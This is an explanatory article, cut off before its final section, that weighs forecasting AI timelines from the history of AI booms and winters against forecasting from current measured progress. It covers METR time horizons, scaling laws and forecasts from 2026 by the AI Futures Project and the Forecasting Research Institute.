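# AI timelines: should forecasts start from current progress or from the history of AI booms and winters?

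## What the dispute is about

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. The most useful timelines give probabilities for different years, such as a 20% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Most of the argument concerns human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, including accounting, law and programming, as well as people can. Many writers instead use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but not always with quite the same meaning.

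Forecasters in late 2026 have conflicting evidence. Present systems are improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half of software work, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8 METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with a horizon of just over three hours.

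But the field has had impressive results and made large promises before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in a study of past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Disappointments like this helped bring on AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply after a time of high expectations. People in the field have used the term since a conference panel in 1984.

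The dispute is over which of these a forecaster should begin with, and how far the other should then move the answer.

### Inside and outside views

In the kitchen example, the household could list the jobs (plumbing, cabinets, tiling), estimate how long each will take and add up the days. This is an inside view, a forecast made from the details and causes of the case at hand. Or the household could ignore the plans and ask how long the builder's last ten kitchens took. This is an outside view, a forecast made from how similar past cases turned out. Those ten kitchens are the reference class, the past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the present one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, so if seven of the ten kitchens ran more than a month late, the base rate of such delays is 70%.

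Choosing the reference class is the hard part. The household could use this builder's kitchens, every kitchen in the town, or building work in general, and get a different base rate each time. An AI forecaster has the same problem. There have been only a handful of AI booms (periods of fast-growing investment and expectations, whether or not a collapse follows), but many technology booms. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) counted some 200 that needed a physical buildout, including British bicycle-making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices down by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Investors can use that base rate, but forecasting when AI will match a good lawyer requires a further argument connecting share prices to abilities.

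The inside view and the outside view can each lead to optimism or doubt. A close look at how present systems work could reveal a reason for them to stall, and a forecaster who extends a trend line also relies on a past record, though a shorter and more recent one.

### Two ways of building AI

Symbolic AI applies hand-written rules and logic to symbols, such as words or the pieces on a chessboard. Programmers write down what a person would need to know, and the program applies it step by step. An expert system, the form that companies bought in the 1980s, applies rules from human specialists to a narrow task. One of the best known configured customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation. A rule in such a program might add a controller to any order that includes a disk drive but no controller for it. The program does not improve with use, and somebody has to write new rules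 when a new product comes out.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of the connections they came through, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. During training, the computer goes through a very large number of examples, compares the network's answers with the correct ones, and slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. A network can therefore learn to recognize a cat without anyone writing a rule for what a cat looks like. The perceptron of the 1950s was an early network with one layer of adjustable connections. Deep learning uses many layers, and the large language models behind today's chatbots are deep networks that learn mainly by predicting text.

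The choice of reference class depends partly on why earlier AI systems failed. If the expert systems of the 1980s failed because of a problem specific to hand-written rules, their failure is weak evidence about neural networks. But perceptrons also disappointed people, and they were neural networks.

### The episodes

These are the episodes that people usually have in mind when they appeal to the history of AI.

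| Period | Episode | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–1966 | Machine translation | Georgetown University and IBM showed a machine translating 49 selected Russian sentences; US government funding ended after a critical report in 1966. |
| 1958–1969 | Perceptrons | Frank Rosenblatt promoted a machine that learned from examples; Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on its limits in 1969. |
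| 1970s | Lighthill report and US defence cuts | Sir James Lighthill's 1973 report criticised AI research in Britain; British and US government agencies cut their support. |
| 1980 to early 1990s | Expert systems | Corporate spending on AI passed $1 billion by 1985; the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. |
| From 2012 | Deep learning | Many-layered neural networks drew in researchers and companies, and investment rose dramatically. |

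Writers date the winters differently. A common chronology has one from 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 to 2000, but *O que são os ‘invernos da IA’* (2026), from the Brazilian business magazine Exame, ends the second in 1993. Histories also disagree about the first. Muehlhauser found that some start it near 1973, that a standard textbook puts the field's "dose of reality" between 1966 and 1973, and that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson regarded roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Moving the end of the second winter from 1993 to 2000 raises the average length of the two winters from six years to nine and a half.

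### What forecasters now expect

Two forecasts from the first half of 2026 give an idea of what is at stake.

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave forecasts by its researchers for an "automated coder". An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thinks this is as likely as not to have happened, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

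The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other forecasting questions, between April 20 and May 11. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

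It is easy to read the 2050 figure as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the supposition makes it weaker than that. If we treat the median answers as one person's opinion, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, and a straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 gets there in about 2057. (Medians from a whole panel don't combine exactly like this, so the result is rough.)

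The automated coder forecast concerns only programming at AI companies, while the panel's question covers every desk occupation, sets a limit on cost, and requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived. Someone could therefore believe both that AI companies will stop needing human programmers in 2028 and that AGI, by the institute's definition, is more than twenty years away.

The definitions explain only part of the gap, because the forecasters also disagree about the speed of progress. The institute asked when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the general public 2037. In the April update, Kokotajlo thought that an automated coder would need a horizon of about a year at the same success rate, and he expected the automated coder in mid-2028. Both groups used METR's measure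 of task length, so he expected AI to complete year-long tasks before the median expert expected it to complete day-long ones.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines than before. It added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates close to those based on time horizons. The AI Futures Project also calculated that progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would bring the automated coder in mid-2027. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60%, partly to allow for unforeseen causes of delay.

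A much larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Their main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by then at less than 4%. They published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions.

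| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April | Automated coder | Unclear | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April | Automated coder | Unclear | Median mid-2030 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |
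| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | No large deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No large deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

The assumptions behind a forecast matter as much as its dates. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI development, and it decided that future forecasts would describe progress as fast as is technically feasible. The dates it has published since then are therefore conditional on development not being deliberately slowed, and a government that restricted AI development would not prove them wrong. The dates also change considerably. In *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026), a LessWrong contributor noted that the group's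 researchers moved their AGI forecasts later over the course of 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

### Three places to start

Some people start from history. Muehlhauser described encountering the view that today's projections are probably too optimistic because people have repeatedly overhyped AI. A forecaster who accepts this uses the earlier booms as the reference class and predicts a later date, or assigns substantial probability to another winter. Whether that is reasonable depends on how closely those booms resemble the current one and whether so few cases are enough to estimate a base rate.

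Others start from current progress, and they can point out that doubters' recent forecasts have done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. This is some reason to discount the Forecasting Research Institute's later dates. But the evidence covers only 18 months, and Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. The harder issue for this camp is whether a trend in software tasks will continue until AI reaches human level.

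The remaining position is that money and capability need separate forecasts. A funding collapse is a large, lasting fall in spending on AI. A capability stall is a period in which AI systems stop gaining important abilities, regardless of spending. The word "winter" is often used for both, but events in November 2026 showed why they should be kept separate. Seven large technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in about six weeks as investors questioned the spending on AI, according to *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (AFP, The Standard, 2026). In the same month, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. The fall in share prices was not yet a funding collapse either, since Anthropic raised $91 billion in its stock market debut that month. Forecasters who take this position still have to connect the two forecasts, because training and running AI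 systems costs money, and they disagree about how much progress would continue through a long fall in spending.

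## The case for starting from past booms and busts

People who start from history usually accept that today's AI is impressive, but they point out that earlier AI also impressed people, including leading experts, and human-level AI did not follow. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a repeated pattern in which researchers achieve what looks like a breakthrough and predict rapid progress, governments and companies invest heavily, progress stalls, and the money and jobs disappear. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finished her PhD in 1990, early in one of these downturns, and was advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

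Getting from this history to a forecast takes some further premises, and they are not equally strong.

### Experts were impressed before

The successes behind the earlier booms were real. By one estimate, the expert system that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation saved the company $40 million over six years. Herbert Simon had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic before he predicted in 1960 that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has worked in AI since 1976 and watched several of these cycles. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that in each cycle people assumed the favoured technology of the day would deliver every ability they might want.

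How much experts' excitement should move a forecaster depends on how often experts get excited when human-level AI is still far away. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it is near, and that experts would certainly be excited if it were. Their excitement raises that probability to about 53% if they would be excited 10% of the time when it is far away, but only to about 12% if they would be excited 80% of the time. The earlier booms suggest that 80% is closer to the truth.

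Past AI booms and busts are a good reason to ignore excitement, but a much weaker reason to ignore measurements such as METR's time horizons, because these can rise or fall regardless of how anyone feels about them.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books noted how many cases he had collected of small early successes leading to overconfidence. He called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and was still writing about it decades later in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012). The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuous path towards human-level AI since it began, so that any improvement in a program brings the goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying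 that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

A simple version of a problem can leave out what makes the full problem hard. The machine translation program of 1954 had a 250-word vocabulary and worked on sentences its makers had selected. Such a program can mostly avoid deciding which of several meanings a word has. A program that translates ordinary text has to decide this all the time, and doing so often requires knowing what the text is about. Enlarging the dictionary makes the problem worse because it adds more meanings to choose from.

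Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from a working demonstration to widespread use. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service, in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the cars in the city. The Munich car did turn out to be a first step towards driverless taxis, but anyone who expected them in the 1990s was wrong about the date.

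Dreyfus's own record is similarly mixed. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it against people. Dreyfus was right that the AI of the 1960s was far from its goal, but that did not make him reliable about what machines would never do.

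### Promises and plans

The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed the funding cuts of the 1970s on his colleagues' exaggerations. Researchers had promised DARPA, the US defence research agency, much more than they could deliver. They felt unable to promise less in their next proposal than in the last, so they promised more. This can happen even when every applicant is honest, because a funder that picks the most ambitious proposals will tend to fund the groups that most overestimate what they can do.

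AI companies now raise far larger sums, and Brooks thinks exaggerated promises distort the capital markets in much the same way. That is a reason to discount forecasts from people whose companies need investors. The need for investment does less to explain short timelines from people who are not raising money for an AI company, and in Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic over 18 months.

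Honest planners also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. This is called the planning fallacy. In a 1993 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of the time remaining ranged from 18 to 30 months. When someone asked one member, a curriculum expert, how comparable teams had done, he said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. His own estimate had been within the 18 to 30 months. The team finished eight years later.

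Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found the same thing on a much bigger scale. In a database of more than 16,000 projects, including dams, railways and computer systems, only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Flyvbjerg blames both deliberate understatement by people seeking approval and honest optimism, so Moravec's explanation and Kahneman's can both apply to the same project.

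Part of the cause is that small risks compound. If a project has twenty independent steps and each is 95% likely to go to plan, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. Someone who has thought carefully about each step can easily miss this, because no single step looks like a problem.

The planning fallacy is harder to apply to AI timelines. Nobody has built human-level AI before, so no finished projects can serve as a comparison the way the other curriculum teams did. Many AI forecasters also extend a trend instead of adding up steps, and a trend already includes the ordinary delays of the years it covers, though not obstacles that have yet to appear. Halstead made a modest correction of this kind when he lowered the AI Futures Project's 70% to 60%, partly to account for unforeseen causes of delay.

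### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell argues that experts keep making the same mistake because four false assumptions about intelligence make progress look greater than it is. She wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and some of her examples hold up better than others.

The first assumption is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. Her examples include the chess computer Deep Blue and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which one headline called a step toward general intelligence. Deep Blue fits her point well, since its methods were of little use outside games like chess. GPT-3 no longer fits, because developers extended the same approach to systems that hold conversations and complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. People still dispute whether this approach will lead to human-level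 AI, but GPT-3 was a larger step toward more general AI than her comparison implied.

Mitchell also criticises the assumption that machines and people have trouble with the same tasks. Moravec had observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at checkers, yet lacked a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. When researchers at Google DeepMind described the board game Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades was much harder for AI. Mitchell's own examples of things that are easy for people but hard for machines included seeing, walking down a crowded sidewalk and carrying on a conversation. The conversation example has aged worst. Even Brooks wrote that ChatGPT, though inconsistent, had gone well past what people used to expect under the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.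 The physical examples have held up, and in January 2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a household robot that could get around a cluttered home with even one step in it.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that imply a program does more than it does. In 1976 he complained about researchers who named the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND", and suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell applies this criticism to tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, on which machines had outscored people partly by picking up statistical shortcuts. Today's systems can answer questions on far more than those tests covered, so her example now understates what they can do. The warning is still useful because a "three-hour time horizon" sounds like the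 ability to do any three-hour job, although METR's figure comes from software tasks.

The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks with trillions of connections, and that hardware engineers would provide them. She replies that human thinking depends on having a body, emotions and a social life, and that nobody knows whether these can be separated from the rest of thinking. Systems with no body now do a good deal of programming, which counts against the strongest form of her claim. The claim also matters less to a forecast about desk work alone, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, than to one that includes nursing or plumbing.

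Mitchell opened her paper with the failed predictions of self-driving cars by 2020, another example that is now partly out of date. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but there are far fewer of them than the million self-driving Teslas that Elon Musk promised in 2019 to have on the road within a year.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Most sceptics never give dates. On January 1, 2018, however, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" some year, and a few take the form "by" some year.

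In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven more before their dates had arrived, leaving nineteen open.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date given | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
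| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory demo no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | In use no earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | No earlier than 2032 | Still open |
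| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Too optimistic |

The list is less informative than it looks, because "no earlier than 2028" comes true if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Predictions like this can show that Brooks was too pessimistic, but not that his dates were close. He now openly calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but still expects to mark them as not wrong.

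Some of Brooks's scoring also depends on how he defines his milestones, and forecasts are hard to prove wrong if the forecaster can redefine a milestone afterwards. He counts language models as the advance beyond deep learning that he predicted, and as arriving on time, although they are deep networks. A critic could also say that Waymo already offers the taxi service that he expected no earlier than 2032. Brooks objects that Waymo's staff give the cars instructions remotely when the cars get stuck, so this is not the technology that companies had promised. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gives his objection some support, because many Waymos blocked intersections while they waited for a person to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights.

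Brooks was most surprised by the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, about which he had made no prediction. It flew 46 times in its first eight years, and by January 2026 the total was 582. Brooks called this a very high growth rate for any complex technology to sustain. People who expect new technology to spread slowly will tend to miss this sort of growth.

### Slower progress or a collapse

Brooks expects AI to take a long time. He estimates that research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and that even software typically takes twenty years or more to spread. For example, Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. He also estimates that a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. He doubts that the next decade's results will repay the current investment, but his case for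 long timelines does not depend on investors panicking.

Marcus expects a collapse. He argues that language models lack world models, which are internal representations of how things work and relate to one another. Without these, he says, AI cannot be reliable, and unreliability will limit its profits. He adds that the companies all use similar methods and data, so none can keep a lead and price wars reduce their earnings. He expects investors to notice eventually and the spending to end. The economist Servaas Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, also considers the data-centre boom a bubble and expects it to be expensive for society when it bursts.

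Marcus has been early before. In 2022 he argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Marcus (2024), in *First sign of GenAI Winter*, asked whether a drop in early-stage funding was the beginning of the end, but investment kept growing. In August 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing but not terrible. On November 13, 2026, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. He cited steep falls in technology shares and the likelihood that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would stop financing its own customers.

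The timing of the sell-off fits Marcus's prediction better than its causes do. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned after a scandal, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had raised fears of tighter regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO’s exit deepens sector sell-off*. Shares in Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom rose on the same news. Nvidia's shares fell more than 29% in three weeks despite strong quarterly results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Marcus's explanation could still be right, but prices would probably have fallen in a similar way even if language models were perfectly reliable. He had also wondered whether Anthropic's stock market debut would survive the sell-off, but it went ahead that month.

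Neither of his November posts gives a date for human-level AI, and he allows that some future kind of AI may be better. Someone could agree with him about the bubble and still expect human-level AI soon, if they thought research would continue with less money. Mitchell thought in 2021 that the cycle of booms and winters was likely to continue, and also that AI lacked common sense, which no amount of investment was sure to supply.

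### "This time is different"

Sceptics often answer claims about the current boom with an ironic "this time is different", a phrase from the study of financial crises. In their 2009 book of that name, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff collected eight centuries of data from 66 countries. They found that before one crisis after another, people had believed that crises happened to others, in other places and at other times. These people thought they had learned from past mistakes and that the old rules for valuing things no longer applied.

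People in past booms often had sensible reasons for thinking theirs was special, so critics who use the phrase "this time is different" put the burden of proof on whoever claims an exception. If every boom came with such an explanation, having one doesn't show that a boom is a real exception. The person claiming one has to identify a difference that would have prevented the earlier failures. For example, today's computers are vastly more powerful than those of the 1980s, but this only supports the claim if expert systems failed for lack of computing power. When a reader suggested to Brooks that generative AI might spread faster than cars did, he appears to have replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that it came from a wish to live in a special time.

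Reinhart and Rogoff had far more cases to work with than AI forecasters do. They counted at least 250 government defaults on foreign debt since 1800, whereas AI has had perhaps two winters, and the historian Thomas Haigh denies that the first one happened. They also studied financial crises rather than technological progress, and investors can lose money in a boom even when the technology works, as they did with the railways.

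### Would it have dismissed everything that worked?

Critics object that this reasoning would have dismissed every technology that now works, since each of them once didn't. Neural networks are an awkward example for the sceptics. Brooks himself says that people declared them dead many times over the sixty years of research that led to language models. In 2011 a forecaster could have concluded from the disappointing perceptrons of the 1960s and networks of the 1980s and 1990s that a third attempt would fail. A year later deep learning overtook the older methods of image recognition.

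Defenders reply that history only sets a starting probability, which evidence can then raise. The forecaster in 2011 would have been right to give neural networks poor odds and then change their mind soon afterwards. If a piece of evidence is nine times as likely when human-level AI is near as when it is far away, it raises the earlier starting figure of 10% to 50%. A second, independent piece of the same strength raises it to 90%.

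I think that reply is fair from anyone who will say beforehand what evidence would move them that far. It fails for a sceptic who calls each new ability another first step, because they then treat no result as more likely if human-level AI is near than if it is far off, so their starting probability never changes.

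## The case for starting from current technical progress

Forecasters who start from current progress believe they already have strong evidence, because they have measurements that earlier generations lacked. When Herbert Simon made his prediction in 1960, nobody had measured how much more a program could do with ten times the computing power. Today's forecasters know roughly how a model's errors fall as developers use more computing power to train it, and they have several years of data on the length of tasks the best systems can complete. They argue that a measured trend with partly known causes should count for more than a resemblance between this boom and earlier ones.

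They also point out that AI's limits are less stable than they were. Karnofsky (2025) recalls in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about a decade ago, it was easy to name things that almost anyone could do and AI couldn't, such as recognising an object in a picture or making sense of an ambiguous sentence. Those gaps have mostly closed, and researchers now struggle to write tests that stay hard for long.

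The argument also requires that falling errors lead to useful abilities, and that those abilities lead to human-level AI. There is less evidence for the first step than for the fall in errors, and less still for the second.

### Scaling laws and checkable answers

A scaling law is a formula that relates a language model's error in predicting the next word of a text to the resources that went into its training. OpenAI researchers published well-known examples in 2020, and a simple version looks like this:

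L = E + k / C^a

Here L is the error and C is the amount of computing used in training. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Researchers find the constants k and a by training a range of smaller models. The formula assumes that the developer increases model size and training data in step with computing, and fuller versions have separate terms for model size and data.

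Suppose E is 1.7, the second term starts at 1.0, and a is 0.05 (illustrative numbers, but of a realistic size). Every tenfold increase in computing then cuts the second term by about 11%.

| Computing | Second term | Total error | Typical probability given to the correct next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 2.70 | 6.7% |
| 10× | 0.89 | 2.59 | 7.5% |
| 1,000× | 0.71 | 2.41 | 9.0% |

The improvement is expensive, but a developer can predict it before spending the money. OpenAI has now published perplexity, a closely related measure, for successive base models and suggested using it to track progress, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. In the table, perplexity is one divided by the last column, so it falls from about 15 to about 11. The formula can't predict which jobs a model with an error of 2.41 will be able to do.

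Much of the recent progress has come from a second kind of training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell whether an answer works. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% in less than a year. They attributed such gains largely to better techniques rather than larger training runs.

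Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for continued progress because it gave developers a second way to improve their models. It also weakens the claim that forecasters understand the trend's causes, since nobody could use the scaling laws of 2020 to predict how much it would add. Some of the progress it brings may also be a one-off. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that the pace will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing. A company that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by fifty by reallocating existing resources, but a company that already uses half can only double it.

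### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons match what people mean by ability more closely than prediction error does. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises the method, which has five steps.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, it grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31.
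2. People with the right expertise do the tasks while METR times them. For many of the longest tasks METR estimates the time instead.
3. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for running programs and editing files, attempts each task about eight times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. METR reads off the 80% horizon in the same way.

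A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 16 hours. It may need only minutes for a task that takes a person that long, or fail at a ten-minute task that suits it badly.

How long a task takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models succeeded almost every time on the shortest tasks and rarely on the longest. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found a kink in this relation for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so a doubling of task length in that range may not reflect the same gain in ability as a doubling elsewhere.

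Most figures in the series are round numbers from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
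| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours took 35 months and amounts to seven and a half doublings, or one every four to five months. Other estimates are faster or slower, mainly because they start the trend line in different years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, gave a doubling time of about seven months. The next two figures in the table below come from Poleg, who charts METR's results file, and the 89-day figure comes from METR's January revision.

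| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2019 to April 2026 | About 188 days | 3.8× |
| 2023 to April 2026 | About 129 days | 7× |
| 2024 to January 2026 | About 89 days | 17× |

The fastest of these is based on the fewest models and the shortest period, while the slowest gives a lot of weight to systems from before ChatGPT. A rate of about four months is a reasonable middle choice for the next year or two, but the data don't rule out seven months.

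METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model fails as well as many that it completes, and the best models now complete most of the long ones. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

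In November METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. So the trend had continued past the point where the old tasks could measure it.

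### Two other measures

Software tasks are only part of intellectual work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. It estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch lists GPT-4 at about 126 points, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

Epoch estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. That implies a doubling every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and every 3.7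 months at 16.4. The match with METR's figures is reassuring but adds little new evidence, because the rule is based on models that METR had already tested.

Individual tests can go from nearly impossible to useless very quickly. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath collection of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that had defeated every model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell strong models apart. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected many errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, but those changes can't account for most of the rise. However, the problems had answers that a computer could check, and reinforcement learning works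 best on problems of that kind.

### From a day's work to a month's

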